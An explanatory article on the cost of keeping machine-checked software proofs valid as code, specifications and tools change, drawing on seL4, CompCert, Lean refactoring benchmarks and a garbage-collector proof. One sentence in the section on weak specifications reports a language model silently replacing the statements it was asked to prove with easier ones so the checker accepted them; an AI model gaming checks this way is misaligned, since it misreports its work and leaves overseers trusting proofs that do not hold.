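# The cost of keeping software proofs valid when the software changes, and what it implies for verified AI

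## What is a machine-checked software proof, and why does it need upkeep?

A machine-checked software proof is a mathematical argument that a program meets a precise written requirement, in enough detail that another program can check every step. Alan Turing worked out an early argument of this kind in 1949 for a routine that computes factorials, according to *QED at Large*, a survey of the field by Ringer, Palmskog and colleagues (2019). Software to support this work has existed for over 40 years, but the proofs have only recently reached the scale of large software projects.

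A machine-checked proof covers one version of a program. Programmers add features to the program, make it faster and move it to new hardware, and after each change someone has to check whether the proof still holds and fix it if it doesn't. Developers retrain AI systems far more often than anyone redesigns an operating system, so the amount of work this takes matters a great deal for proposals to verify AI.

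Two long-lived projects supply much of the evidence on how much work proof upkeep takes. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. In 2009, its developers finished proving that its C code follows a formal description of its behaviour, and they have kept extending the proof since. CompCert is a compiler that translates C programs into assembly code, with a proof that the translation preserves what the program does. Its developers made their first public release in 2008, and in March 2026 they announced its qualification for a flight computer on ATR 42/72 aircraft.

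### One small function

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by looking at the middle element and throwing away the half that can't contain the value. To do this it needs a midpoint function, which takes two positions, `low` and `high`, and returns a position between them:

`mid(low, high) = low + (high - low) / 2`

The division rounds down. A *specification* is a formal statement of what a program must do. A reasonable one for this function is that whenever 0 ≤ `low` ≤ `high` ≤ 2³¹ − 1, the result lies between `low` and `high`, and no step of the calculation exceeds 2³¹ − 1, the largest value an ordinary 32-bit integer can hold.

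The proof is short. The difference `high - low` is at least zero, so half of it lies between zero and the full difference. Adding `low` then gives a number between `low` and `high`. The fact about halves is useful elsewhere, so a proof engineer would make it a *lemma*, a separate result that other proofs can cite, or find it already proved in a library.

To have a machine check this, the engineer writes it as a *proof script* in a *proof assistant*, a program such as Isabelle/HOL, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean. The script for the midpoint might have three commands: replace `mid` by its definition, cite the lemma about halves, and finish with linear arithmetic. Each command, or tactic, either proves the current goal or reduces it to smaller ones. Tactics can be complex, and even buggy, with little risk, because a small program checks every step they produce and rejects invalid ones. Ringer and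 colleagues restrict their survey to tools built this way.

Binary search also has a loop, so its proof needs an *invariant*, a property that holds in every state the program can reach. Here the invariant is that the value, if it is in the list, lies between `low` and `high`. The engineer shows that this is true at the start and that each pass through the loop keeps it true. Reading the list at position `mid` is safe only because `mid` lies between `low` and `high`, so the proof of the search cites the theorem about the midpoint. seL4 has about 80 invariants, according to *seL4*, its developers' 2010 account of the project. One of the simpler ones is that no two kernel objects overlap in memory.

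The last piece is the *refinement proof*, which shows that a more abstract description allows every behaviour of the implementation. For example, "return any position between `low` and `high`" is an abstract description of the midpoint function, and code that always picks the middle refines it. Similarly, seL4's abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any thread that is ready to run. A second, more detailed description narrows this to a fixed priority scheme, which the C code implements. To prove refinement, the engineer defines a relation between concrete and abstract states, then shows that for any related pair, every step from the concrete state has a matching step from the abstract state, and the resulting states are also related. The seL4 team did this twice, from the C code to the detailed description and from there to the abstract specification. Refinement is transitive, so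 the C code refines the abstract specification.

### Writing the steps or calling a solver

In a proof assistant, a person usually supplies the main steps. Tools such as Dafny, or Verus for the Rust language, split the labour differently. The programmer writes the requirement into the program as annotations, roughly like this:

```
method Mid(low: int32, high: int32) returns (m: int32)
  requires 0 <= low <= high
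  ensures  low <= m <= high
{ m := low + (high - low) / 2; }
```

The tool turns code and annotations into proof obligations, which are logical formulas that must all hold, and passes them to an *SMT solver*, an automatic prover such as Z3. For the midpoint, the obligations are that the subtraction and the addition stay in range and that the result falls between the two inputs. The programmer doesn't write a proof script, but still has to supply the invariant for a loop. When the solver can't prove an obligation, the programmer adds intermediate assertions until it can.

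Solvers are also good at finding mistakes. The documentation of SBV, a Haskell library that calls them, includes an example that computes a midpoint the obvious way, as `(low + high) / 2`. The library reports without guidance that the addition can overflow.

But translating a program into a solver's formulas loses source-level structure, as *ExVerus* (2026) points out, which makes it harder to trace a failure back to the program. Users must also trust the solver, which is itself a large piece of software. The seL4 project uses Z3 and another solver for the final link between C code and machine code, and seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges that these solvers give less assurance than Isabelle/HOL does.

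When the software changes, Dafny or Verus generates new proof obligations and runs the solver on them. If the solver succeeds, nobody has to do anything. A proof assistant instead reruns the old proof script, and someone has to edit the script wherever it no longer works.

### What a finished proof covers

A finished proof shows that one version of the code meets one specification under one set of assumptions. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Releases*, each seL4 release therefore has a file that lists the matching revision of the proofs and the version of Isabelle that can check them.

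Even within a release, the guarantee depends on the build. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists the build for one 32-bit Arm board as having proofs of functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality and correct translation to machine code. The 64-bit Intel build has only a proof of functional correctness, which does not cover the "fast path", an optimised route through the kernel.

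A proof's *trusted base* is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. For seL4 on Arm, this includes about 340 lines of assembly code, some 1,200 lines of boot code, the hardware, and any device that writes directly to memory. It also includes Isabelle's proof checker, though the seL4 Foundation advises people to worry about the other items first. CompCert's theorem covers compilation from parsed source code to assembly language. The CompCert developers have not verified the assembler and linker that then produce the executable.

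The midpoint function is a famous example of an assumption going wrong. Joshua Bloch, then an engineer at Google, described it in 2006 in *Extra, Extra*. The programming textbook *Programming Pearls* contained a binary search that its author, Jon Bentley, had proved correct and then tested. It computed the midpoint as `(low + high) / 2`. So did Bloch's own version in the standard Java library, where the bug remained for about nine years until it broke someone's program. The formula is correct for integers of unlimited size, but with 32-bit integers, the sum of two large positions can exceed 2³¹ − 1 and wrap around to a negative number.

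A proof assistant would not have helped if the engineer had modelled positions as unlimited integers, because the theorem is true of that model and the assistant would have accepted the proof. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, point out that a proof applies to a formal model of a system, so events in the real world can't refute it. They give the example of Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours. It can compromise a verified system even though the theorem is still true of the model.

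A specification can also leave out something people intended. The midpoint function's specification doesn't require the result to be near the middle, so a function that always returns `low` satisfies it, even though it makes binary search slowly check the list one element at a time. Weak specifications are a current problem with AI-written proofs. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes a language model that silently replaced the statements it was supposed to prove with easier ones, which gave the checker no reason to reject the proofs.

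### Tests degrade, proofs pass or fail

Testing the midpoint calculation exhaustively is impractical. There are about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ allowed pairs of inputs, which would take about 73 years to test at a billion per second. The overflow bug affects almost half of those pairs, but people missed it because it only shows up in lists of about a billion elements or more, and nobody had one in the 1980s.

But tests remain useful when the code changes. Suppose a team has 200 tests for binary search and somebody rewrites the midpoint calculation. If 197 still pass, the team has three failures to investigate, and the other 197 tests provide as much evidence as they did before.

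If one step of a proof script fails, the top-level theorem is not proved for the new version of the software, even if every other step succeeds. The failed attempt is still useful, since the checker can show which lemmas it can still verify and where the script got stuck.

The seL4 project uses this verdict in its daily work. *The seL4 GitHub Test Suite* (Klein, 2022) describes a quick check that looks for changes visible to the proof. If it finds none, the proofs are unaffected. If it finds some, the proofs may still pass, but only a full run of three to four hours can determine whether they do. A separate indicator called ProofSync is green only when the proof applies to the current kernel.

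The project also runs ordinary tests. Some cover code outside the proof, and others check whether the specification matches what the developers intended. The effort seems worthwhile, since the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009, while defects were found in the unverified parts.

### Code, specification and tools

Three things that a finished proof depends on can change. The *code* changes when somebody optimises the midpoint calculation or ports it to a new processor. The *specification* changes when users want a different result, such as the exact middle. Revising the model of the machine also counts as a specification change, because it alters what the theorem means. The *tools* change when a new release of the proof assistant renames a lemma or alters a tactic.

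CompCert went through all three kinds of change in six months. In January 2013 its developers released versions 1.12 and 1.12.1, one for Coq 8.3 and the other for Coq 8.4. CompCert's release notes describe the two versions as functionally identical. In March, version 1.13 changed the formal meaning of C pointers that point just past the end of an array. A compiler's specification depends on the meaning of the source language, so this changed the theorem. In June, version 2.0 brought a new register allocator, the part of the compiler that decides which values to keep in the processor's registers.

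Klein and Kolanski (2021) give a similar list for the kernel in *Proof Robustness in the seL4 Verification*. They add that engineers also rework proofs simply to make them faster or tidier. The list leaves out one familiar item, fixes for implementation bugs, because verified code no longer needs them.

Upkeep therefore means keeping programs, specifications and proofs in step, as *Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* (2020) puts it. An old objection to program proof is that a modified program may be as hard to verify as the original. The same paper responds that repair tools give some reason to expect the modified program to be easier to verify, at least some of the time.

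### A broken proof and a false property

When a checker rejects a proof after a change, there are two very different possibilities. The script may no longer fit although the theorem is still true, or the theorem may have become false. Here are five changes to the midpoint example:

| Change | What moved | Does the function still meet the specification? |
|---|---|---|
| Move the calculation into a helper function | Code | Yes |
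| Rewrite it as `(low + high) / 2` | Code | No: large sums overflow |
| Require the exact middle, rounded down | Specification | Yes |
| Allow negative positions | Specification | No: `high - low` can overflow |
| Install a prover release that renames the lemma about halves | Tools | Yes |

The old three-command script fails in all five cases. In three of them nothing is wrong with the program.

Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured how often harmless changes have this effect. They produced 458 rewritten versions of small Lean programs and had Lean prove that each version gives the same output as its original on every input. Then they reran the original proofs unchanged. When the rewrite moved code into a helper function, only 4.3% of the benchmark's reference proofs still worked on average, even though every specification still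 held. For a function called `lastDigit`, the proof failed with the message "simp made no progress" (`simp` is Lean's simplification tactic). Unfolding the definition now exposed only a call to the helper, and the proof script had no instruction for going further.

That 4.3% comes from 46 very simple tasks, typically with one line of code, whose proofs were never meant to survive change, so it shouldn't be read as a failure rate for something like seL4. The damage was also minor. Replacing a single name in the script repaired 51 of the 54 failures that Mandiga and Li considered eligible for such a fix.

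Repair of this sort has a clear target because, as *QED at Large* notes, the theorem serves as the specification for the repaired proof. Most people fixing ordinary bugs have less to go on. If the property has become false, though, no edit to the script will help, and someone must change the code or accept a different specification. A rejected script often doesn't show whether the property is still true, so an engineer who mistakes the overflowing midpoint for a routine breakage can spend a long time trying to prove something false.

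## How large are the proofs, and what did they cost to write?

The proof script for the midpoint function had three commands. The first complete proof for seL4 had about 200,000 lines, for a kernel with 8,700 lines of C. *Proof Statistics*, a page from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, puts the proof's printed length at roughly 3,500 pages. The machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem, a mathematical result famous for its long proof, takes about 60,000 lines. *Challenges and Experiences in Managing Large-Scale Proofs*, by Bourke, Daum and colleagues, puts an average PhD thesis in Isabelle at about 30,000 lines.

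Few other software projects have proofs on this scale. Verisoft set out to verify a whole computer system, from the hardware up. CertiKOS is an operating system kernel, and SeKVM is a hypervisor, which lets several operating systems share one machine. Their proofs are in Rocq. Ironclad is a set of secure applications with proofs in Dafny. The figures for CertiKOS, SeKVM and Ironclad come from *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a blog post about misleading statistics in verification papers.

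| System | Date of figures | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof lines per code line | Person-years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, whole project | 2009 | 8,700 | 200,000 | 23 | 25 | Trustworthy Systems |
| seL4, hand-written kernel proof | 2009 | 8,500 | 165,000 | 19 | 11 | *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* |
| CompCert 1.9.1 | about 2012 | – | 101,608 | – | – | Bourke and colleagues |
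| Verisoft | about 2012 | – | about 500,000 | – | – | Bourke and colleagues |
| CertiKOS | 2025 | 6,500 | 95,000 | 15 | – | *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* |
| SeKVM | 2025 | 3,800 | 24,000 | 6 | – | *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* |
| Ironclad | 2025 | 7,000 | 33,000 | 5 | – | *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* |

A dash means the source gives no figure. CompCert's developers wrote most of the compiler in Rocq itself, so its total includes both program and proof.

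Even for seL4 alone, the ratio ranges from 17 to 27 lines of proof per line of code, depending on what you count. The team verified only 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, because it left out the boot code. *Experience Report* (Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone, 2009) gives the proof as "more than 150,000 lines". Trustworthy Systems describes all 200,000 lines as manually written, while *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* puts the manual part at 165,000 and says that tools generated some of the rest.

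### Three prices for one proof

Published figures for the effort behind seL4 run from 11 to 25 person-years. They differ because they cover different work.

The highest figure, 25 person-years, covers all the work. In Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, it includes exploratory work and models that the team later didn't use. Trustworthy Systems gives the same figure for the design, documentation, implementation and verification of the kernel. The two descriptions don't quite match, but the difference can't be very large, since designing and coding the kernel took only about 2.2 person-years.

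The 20 person-year figure is for the proof work. The team spent about nine of those years on frameworks, proof tools and libraries that other projects can reuse, such as a library for reasoning about fixed-size machine words. The remaining 11 person-years, shown in the table, went into proofs specific to seL4. Klein puts this part at about 12.

The figure of 20 or 25 person-years applies to a team starting from nothing, and the figure of 11 or 12 to a team that already has the tools. Klein estimated that the same team could verify a similar kernel again in eight to ten. He puts the cost at about $700 per line of code for the whole project, under $350 for the kernel verification alone, and about $230 for a repeat. The quoted price for certifying software to a high level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard, was $1,000 per line. Klein concedes that the comparison isn't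 entirely fair, because certification mostly addresses security properties and involves more than verification.

Compared with ordinary development, the proof was expensive. Even 11 person-years is five times what it took to design and write the kernel.

### Twice the lines, twice the weeks

In *Productivity for proof engineering*, Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014) looked for a typical amount of effort per line of proof in the history of nine projects associated with L4.verified, the project that verified seL4. According to *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, a later summary by Klein, Andronick and colleagues from the same group, six of the nine were proofs and three were large specifications.

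Staples and colleagues first compared each project's total effort, in person-weeks, with its final size in lines. The relation was close to linear, with an R² of 0.914 (R² is the share of the variation that the fitted line accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit). For 24 contributions by individual engineers, they then compared self-reported effort with the total size of the changes each engineer had made, including changes to lines that may not have survived. That relation was also linear, with an R² of 0.93.

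Within this group, a proof twice as long took about twice as much work. That is useful for a project manager to know, and it wasn't obvious beforehand, because each line could have taken more work as the proof grew too big for anyone to understand in full.

But with only nine points, a couple of very large projects can make the data look much closer to a straight line. The data also come from one group working on one kernel in one proof assistant. Klein and colleagues report that the two analyses gave significantly different slopes. One likely reason is that engineers rewrite and delete lines, so a line in the finished proof represents more work than a line in a single change.

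The rate doesn't carry over to other kinds of proof. Aspinall and Kaliszyk describe a team that formalised a mathematics book on lattices in Mizar, another proof assistant. The team produced 124,628 lines in a little over five person-years, or nearly 25,000 lines per person-year, compared with 15,000 for the hand-written seL4 proof.

### Measuring the statement

Proof size is hard to use in practice for predicting effort, because nobody knows how long a proof will be until it is written. In *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) therefore chose a measure available earlier, the size of the statement to be proved. They collected 15,018 lemmas, with more than 215,000 lines of proof, from four parts of the seL4 verification and two projects in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library of Isabelle developments.

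The researchers measured the *raw size* of a statement by counting the distinct defined terms needed to write it, including the terms used in their definitions, and so on recursively. Counting characters would be useless, since a statement like "the kernel satisfies its specification" can be short even when it depends on many definitions.

Matichuk's *Automation for Proof Engineering* (2018) gives a small example of how raw size is counted. Suppose proposition A rests on 100 definitions and B on 200, with no overlap. Define C as "not A, or not B". Its raw size is 303: 100 + 200, plus one each for "not", "or" and C itself. Define E as "exactly one of B and C". This adds E and the "exactly one of" operator, for a total of 305, because C already includes B. The statement "E implies A or not B" adds only the implication, so its raw size is 306, even though it fits on one line.

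Proof size is cumulative too. It is the number of lines needed to state and prove a lemma, plus the lines for every other lemma in the same project that it relies on. Lemmas from existing libraries are excluded.

On these measures, proof size grew roughly with the square of statement size. A straight line fitted much worse, as did an exponential curve, and a cubic one was barely better. The quality of the quadratic fit varied a lot:

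| Project | Lemmas | R², raw size | R², idealised size |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 abstract invariants | 2,790 | 0.845 | 0.937 |
| seL4 refinement | 4,143 | 0.724 | 0.799 |
| seL4 access control | 724 | 0.735 | 0.889 |
| seL4 confidentiality | 1,665 | 0.154 | 0.730 |
| JinjaThreads, a Java-like language | 5,215 | 0.457 | 0.694 |
| SAT solver | 481 | 0.798 | 0.802 |

The fit for confidentiality, at 0.154, is very poor, and the researchers looked for the cause. They found a cluster of lemmas with a raw size of around 2,000 and almost no proof. These lemmas mentioned the kernel's entire abstract specification but stated something general that didn't depend on it. So the researchers defined an *idealised size*, which leaves out any definition whose content the proof never uses. This improved the fit in all six projects.

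Computing the idealised size requires the finished proof, so it can help explain a proof's length but can't predict it. Raw size is available before the proof exists, but it failed on the confidentiality lemmas. Klein and colleagues suggest that an engineer could roughly estimate the idealised size beforehand by removing obviously irrelevant definitions by hand.

The 15,018 data points are also not fully independent. A lemma's proof size includes the proofs of the lemmas it depends on, so the same few thousand lines can be counted in many points. This doesn't make the curve wrong, but the effective sample is smaller than 15,018.

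The quadratic pattern doesn't hold for all proofs. Klein and colleagues report a follow-up study of the whole Archive, in which the quadratic curve fitted well (R² above 0.7) for only about 50 of some 200 entries. Many of the best fits were software verification entries. Matichuk's counterexample from mathematics is Fermat's Last Theorem, which is easy to state but took over 350 years to prove.

### What doubling a statement predicts

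For the seL4 abstract invariants, which have the best fit, the curve in Matichuk's thesis is:

`lines of proof = 0.04325 x² − 4.399 x + 100.4`

where `x` is the idealised size of the statement. A statement of size 400 should need about 5,260 lines. One of size 800 should need about 24,260, which is 4.6 times as many. Going from 200 to 400 multiplies the prediction by 5.5. For very large statements the factor settles towards four, as you'd expect from a square. If effort is proportional to lines, doubling a statement of size 400 would also mean between four and five times the work.

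For the main theorem of this part of the proof, which has an idealised size of 949, the formula predicts about 34,900 lines. The real proof has 32,214, so the prediction is 8% too high. The formula fails for small statements of size 35 to 67, where it predicts a negative number of lines.

The projects' curves have the same shape, but their coefficients differ too much for this curve to be used for a different project. The coefficient of `x²` is 0.006 for seL4's access control proof and 4.1 for the SAT solver, which is nearly 700 times as large.

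Matichuk argues that showing `n` properties hold across `k` lines of code takes something like `n × k` lines of proof. In a kernel, most features touch data that other features use, so the team has to check every invariant against every operation. A bigger kernel has more invariants and more operations, so its proof grows faster than its code.

Matichuk suggests that quadratic growth would bring the proof of a 100,000-line system, about ten times the size of seL4, into the tens of millions of lines. At seL4's rate of 15,000 lines per person-year, 50 million lines would take more than 3,000 person-years. This extrapolation is very rough. It extends results about lemmas to whole systems and assumes that the larger system is as interconnected as a microkernel. Klein and colleagues also acknowledge that the separate studies of code, specification, proof and effort didn't measure exactly the same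 things. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* suggests that, because growth is quadratic, splitting a system into ten independent modules would reduce the total effort to about a tenth. The post calls this argument vastly oversimplified and expresses doubt that anyone could split up seL4 in this way.

### What a line count leaves out

*Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* argues that the ratio of lines of proof to lines of code means very little, using a function that sorts a list as its main example. If that is right, the table near the start of this section is weaker evidence than it seems that verification has become much more efficient. The ratio there falls from about 20 for seL4 to five or six for Ironclad and SeKVM.

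A weak specification for a sorting function could require only that the output has the right length and is in order. A function that ignores the numbers in its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would satisfy it. A stronger specification adds that every output element must appear in the input, but this still allows a function to turn [1, 0, 1] into [0, 0, 1]. A complete specification also requires each number to appear the same number of times in both lists. The code is identical in all three cases, but each stronger specification needs a longer proof, so the weakest one has the lowest ratio of proof to code.

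The size of the specification explains much of the gap in proof length between seL4 and SeKVM. The seL4 specification has 4,900 lines and SeKVM's has 1,700. If proof length grows with the square of specification length, seL4's proof should be about 8.3 times as long as SeKVM's. It is 6.9 times as long, slightly less than predicted. The rule fails badly for CertiKOS, which has the smallest specification of the four and 95,000 lines of proof. Ironclad's proof is less than half as long as the rule predicts from seL4. This makes sense because Ironclad uses Dafny, whose solver handles proof steps that an engineer would otherwise have to write out.

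The post's objection to the ratio is valid, even though the post defends seL4's record and four systems are too few to show which team was most productive.

Proof style also changes the line count, so a line is not a standard unit. Isabelle engineers can write a proof as a sequence of commands, or in a more readable style that states the intermediate facts. L4.verified and Verisoft mixed the two, and Bourke and colleagues saw no clear benefit in either. Their figures suggest that habits differed widely between projects, with about 18 total lines per lemma in L4.verified, 27 in CompCert and 57 in Verisoft. This comparison is crude because the totals include definitions and other text.

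Automation makes lines of proof an even less reliable measure. The L4.verified engineers wrote between 10 and 20 small automated tactics, including a tool that states and proves simple facts about whole sets of functions at once. Around 2012, people had stated 22,000 of the project's lemmas by hand, and tools had generated another 73,000. An engineer who spends a month on a tactic that removes 5,000 lines of repetitive proof has done valuable work, but looks unproductive if measured by lines written. Duplication, on the other hand, inflates the count. Bourke and colleagues report that engineers sometimes proved the same fact twice because they couldn't find the first version.

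Some work leaves no lines in the final proof, such as the unused models counted in Klein's 25 person-years and any proofs the team discarded when an invariant turned out to be wrong. Verification also uncovered 144 bugs in the C code, and each fix could force engineers to redo finished proofs. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation* lists as open research questions how much rework wrong invariants and bug fixes cause, and whether there is a better measure of proof size than lines.

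### From the first proof to the next change

All of these figures are for writing a proof for the first time. Klein and colleagues state that they studied only initial development, not maintenance, which Bourke and colleagues found eventually becomes the dominant activity.

Scaling down the initial effort, so that changing 1% of the code takes 1% of 20 person-years, doesn't reliably predict how much work a change will take. Nearly half of that total went into tools and libraries, which the team doesn't have to build again for each change. This makes the estimate too high, but other factors can make it far too low.

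Two systems can take the same effort to verify but different amounts of effort to change. Suppose one has 10 properties and 100 functions, and the other has 50 properties and 20 functions. Each needs 1,000 small proofs to show that every function preserves every property, so the initial effort is the same if the proofs are equally hard. Adding one function requires 10 new proofs in the first system and 50 in the second, while adding one property requires 100 in the first and 20 in the second. seL4 has about 80 invariants, and a new kernel operation has to preserve all of them even if its code is only a few lines long.

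The same change can also affect two proofs of the same length differently. Bourke and colleagues found that proofs in Isabelle's more readable style tend to be more robust to changes in the behaviour of automated tactics. But those proofs state more intermediate facts, so engineers have more statements to update when a definition changes.

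## Why does a change break a proof?

A proof script refers to definitions and lemmas by name, follows the way a function happens to be written, covers a fixed list of cases, and relies on invariants. A program change that affects any of these can break the proof, and the repair can range from replacing one word to rethinking the argument. Scripts also stop working when the program hasn't changed, because someone upgraded the proof assistant or a solver's search went differently.

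| What changed | Why the proof fails | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| A definition or lemma has a new name or location | The script cites a name that no longer exists | Replace the name |
| A function has a new structure but the same behaviour | A step meets an expression it has no rule for | Unfold one more definition or adjust a few steps |
| A data type has a new case or field | The old proofs cover only the old cases | Prove the new case in each affected lemma |
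| An invariant is now false | Part of the argument is wrong | Find a new invariant and redo whatever used the old one |
| The proof assistant has a new version | Names, syntax or automation differ | Mostly small edits |
| A solver gets the same problem in a different form | Its search takes a different path | Add hints or hide irrelevant facts |

### A name the script can't find

In 2023, Isabelle's developers renamed a library file from `Euclidean_Division` to `Euclidean_Rings`, because "Euclidean division" usually means an operation on integers and the file was more general. Luan, Sanan and colleagues give this as a typical harmless-looking change in *Why the Proof Fails in Different Versions of Theorem Provers*. The mathematics stayed the same, but files that imported the old name no longer loaded. Search and replace fixes this kind of breakage.

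Some missing names are harder to trace. Isabelle generates certain facts from definitions. When the library's developers changed the definition of `fmember` to an abbreviation, the generated fact `fmember_def` disappeared, and scripts that cited it failed even though nobody had deleted a lemma with that name. An old name can also come to refer to a different object. Isabelle then finds that object, and the failure shows up later as a type error or a step that doesn't work.

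### The same function, written differently

Moving code into a helper function is a change of this kind. Mandiga and Li tested this and other rewrites with their benchmark, RefactorProof, by rerunning old Lean proofs on the rewritten programs. The experiment also covered proofs written by language models.

The researchers started from VERINA, a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean, of which 185 compiled in their setup. A program applied five kinds of rewrite to the code, and Lean certified 458 of the results as equivalent to the originals. They left the specification and the old proof byte-for-byte unchanged, and did not let the old proof use the certificate of equivalence.

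For each task, the survival rate is

`survival = variants on which the old proof still passes / all variants of the task`

and the overall score is the average of these rates over all tasks that have a proof. If one task's proof survives on 1 of 4 variants and another's on 2 of 2, the score is (25% + 100%) / 2 = 62.5%, even though only half of the six variants survived.

VERINA includes handwritten reference proofs for 46 tasks. Mandiga and Li compared these with proofs from three language models trained for Lean: DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and two sizes of Goedel-Prover-V2.

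| Rewrite | Certified variants | Reference proofs surviving | Model-written proofs surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the whole body a local name | 180 | 100% | 100% |
| Move the body into a helper function | 178 | 2.2% | 10.0–25.0% |
| Swap operands, such as `a + b` to `b + a` | 50 | 18.2% | 54.5–60.6% |
| Invert a condition and exchange its branches | 32 | 66.7% | 87.5–100% |
| Move one branch into a helper function | 18 | 18.2% | 20.0–25.0% |

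Mandiga and Li classify the two helper rewrites as structural. Between 13.3% and 26.8% of model-written proofs remained valid after these rewrites, depending on the model, compared with 4.3% of reference proofs.

For `lastDigit`, the function whose proof got stuck in the earlier example, the rewrite looks roughly like this:

```
-- before
def lastDigit (n : Nat) : Nat := n % 10

-- after
private def helper (n : Nat) : Nat := n % 10
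def lastDigit (n : Nat) : Nat := helper n
```

Before the rewrite, unfolding `lastDigit` produces a goal about `n % 10`, and Lean's simplifier has many rules about remainders. After the rewrite, the goal is about `helper n`, and the reference proof stops there. If an engineer adds `helper` to the list of definitions to unfold, the goal is about `n % 10` again and the rest of the script works.

The proof by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B still passed after the same rewrite. It relied on definitional equality, where a step such as `lastDigit n = n % 10 := rfl` has Lean check that both sides compute to the same thing. To do this, Lean unfolds the definitions it needs, including a helper that didn't exist when the model wrote the proof.

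Model-written proofs with a step of this form survived structural rewrites on all six tasks where they occurred, compared with 6 of 31 tasks for other model-written proofs. But the step also spells out the body of the function, so it fails when somebody swaps operands or inverts a condition. Under those rewrites, proofs with the step survived on none of three tasks, while proofs that passed the definition to the simplifier survived on 17 of 19. These samples are tiny, and instructing the models to begin by unfolding the function moved the results in different directions for different models.

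Even when few proofs survive a change, repairing the broken ones can take little work. Adding the helper's name to one command repaired 51 of 54 eligible reference proofs and 58 of 85 eligible model-written ones. The median change was two tokens on one line. The lower rate for the models is probably due to style. The edit worked in 53 of 57 cases when the command was `unfold`, which nearly all the reference proofs use, but in only 16 of 37 when it was `simp`, which the models tend to use.

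The 46 tasks with reference proofs are simpler than the rest of VERINA. Only 6.5% are recursive, compared with more than half of the remaining tasks, which have a median of eight lines. The fairest comparison between models and reference proofs, on tasks where both had a proof, covers only 21 to 25 tasks, none of them recursive. On those tasks, the models were ahead by 16 to 20 percentage points over all rewrites. The models are small and open, with at most 32 billion parameters, and proved only 14% to 16% of VERINA's tasks within five attempts. The five rewrites don't include a new algorithm or a new data representation, which are the changes most likely to need substantial work.

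When a model had produced several valid proofs for the same task, on 54% to 71% of tasks at least one variant broke some of those proofs but not others. This is a problem for anyone who wants to keep machine-written proofs for a long time, because proofs that are equally good when written can differ in how well they survive changes.

### A new case or a new field

The next kind of change adds something the old proof doesn't cover. *QED at Large* gives the example of a verified matcher for regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. Its data type has six cases: the pattern that matches nothing, the empty string, a single character, a choice between two patterns, one pattern followed by another, and repetition. Seven rules define which strings match.

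Suppose somebody adds a seventh case, an optional pattern. It needs two new matching rules, since an optional pattern matches either the empty string or whatever the inner pattern matches. The matching function also needs a new branch. How much new work each proof needs depends on its structure. A proof by induction on patterns has one part for each case of the data type, so it needs one new part. A proof by induction on the matching rules needs two, one for each new rule. If the project has 30 lemmas of the first sort and 20 of the second, the engineer has 70 new goals to prove. A lemma that only concerns choices, such as the fact that "a or b" matches the same strings as "b or a", needs no change.

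Automation may prove many of the 70 goals, and all of them are easy to find because the proof assistant reports which cases are missing. The old parts of each proof usually still work. But the new case may be harder than the old ones. If the new feature were "matches the first pattern but not the second", a lemma stating that a larger set of inner matches gives a larger set of outer matches would be false.

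A new data field has a similar effect. If no lemma depends on the field, the work is mostly updating scripts that build or take apart the record, but a field that affects behaviour can turn up in almost every statement. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes a garbage collector to which the developers added a new record of certain pointers. The formal relation between memory before and after a collection then needed extra arguments for that record, and so did the lemmas about it.

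### An invariant that is no longer true

CertiGC, Wang's verified garbage collector, also had the deepest kind of proof breakage. It is written in C, with proofs in Rocq, and finds memory that a running program no longer needs. It divides objects into generations by age. Most objects are needed only briefly, so the collector usually examines only a young generation, copies the objects still in use to an older one, and reclaims the rest.

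The original proof covered programs that never modify an object after creating it. An object can then only point to things that already existed when the program created it, so older objects never point to younger ones. The proof used this as an invariant, `no_backward_edge`, which makes it safe to collect a young generation without searching older generations for pointers into it.

Then the developers wanted to support programs that do modify objects, for which the invariant is false. Suppose such a program changes a field of an object x in generation 2 to point to y in generation 0. If that field holds the only pointer to y, a collector that looks only at generation 0 and the program's own variables will miss y and reclaim memory that is still in use.

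The developers changed the collector so that each such write adds the field's location to a list called a remembered set, whose entries the collector treats as extra starting points. The replacement invariant, `no_unrecorded_backward_edge`, allows pointers from old objects to young ones as long as the right remembered set lists them. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, proposed this invariant, and Wang judged it to be the right one.

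The new invariant is weaker than the old one, so everything that relied on the old one needed another look. Here is a simplified dependency graph, in which each item depends on the one above it that it hangs from:

```
invariant: no pointers from old objects to young ones
|   (GCGraph.v, spatial_gcgraph.v)
|
+-- theorem that collection preserves live data
|       (gc_correct.v)
|
+-- specification of the C functions
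    |   (gc_spec.v)
    |
    +-- proof of one collection step
        |   (verif_do_generation.v)
        |
        +-- proof of the whole collection loop
                (verif_garbage_collect.v)
```

Wang lists repairs in every part of this graph. The proof of one collection step had to include the new pass over the remembered set. The proof of the loop had to establish a new fact, that after the collector empties the remembered set of the generation it has just processed, every remaining pointer from old to young is still on some list. The theorem about live data kept its conclusion but needed new assumptions and a new argument in which remembered pointers temporarily count as starting points.

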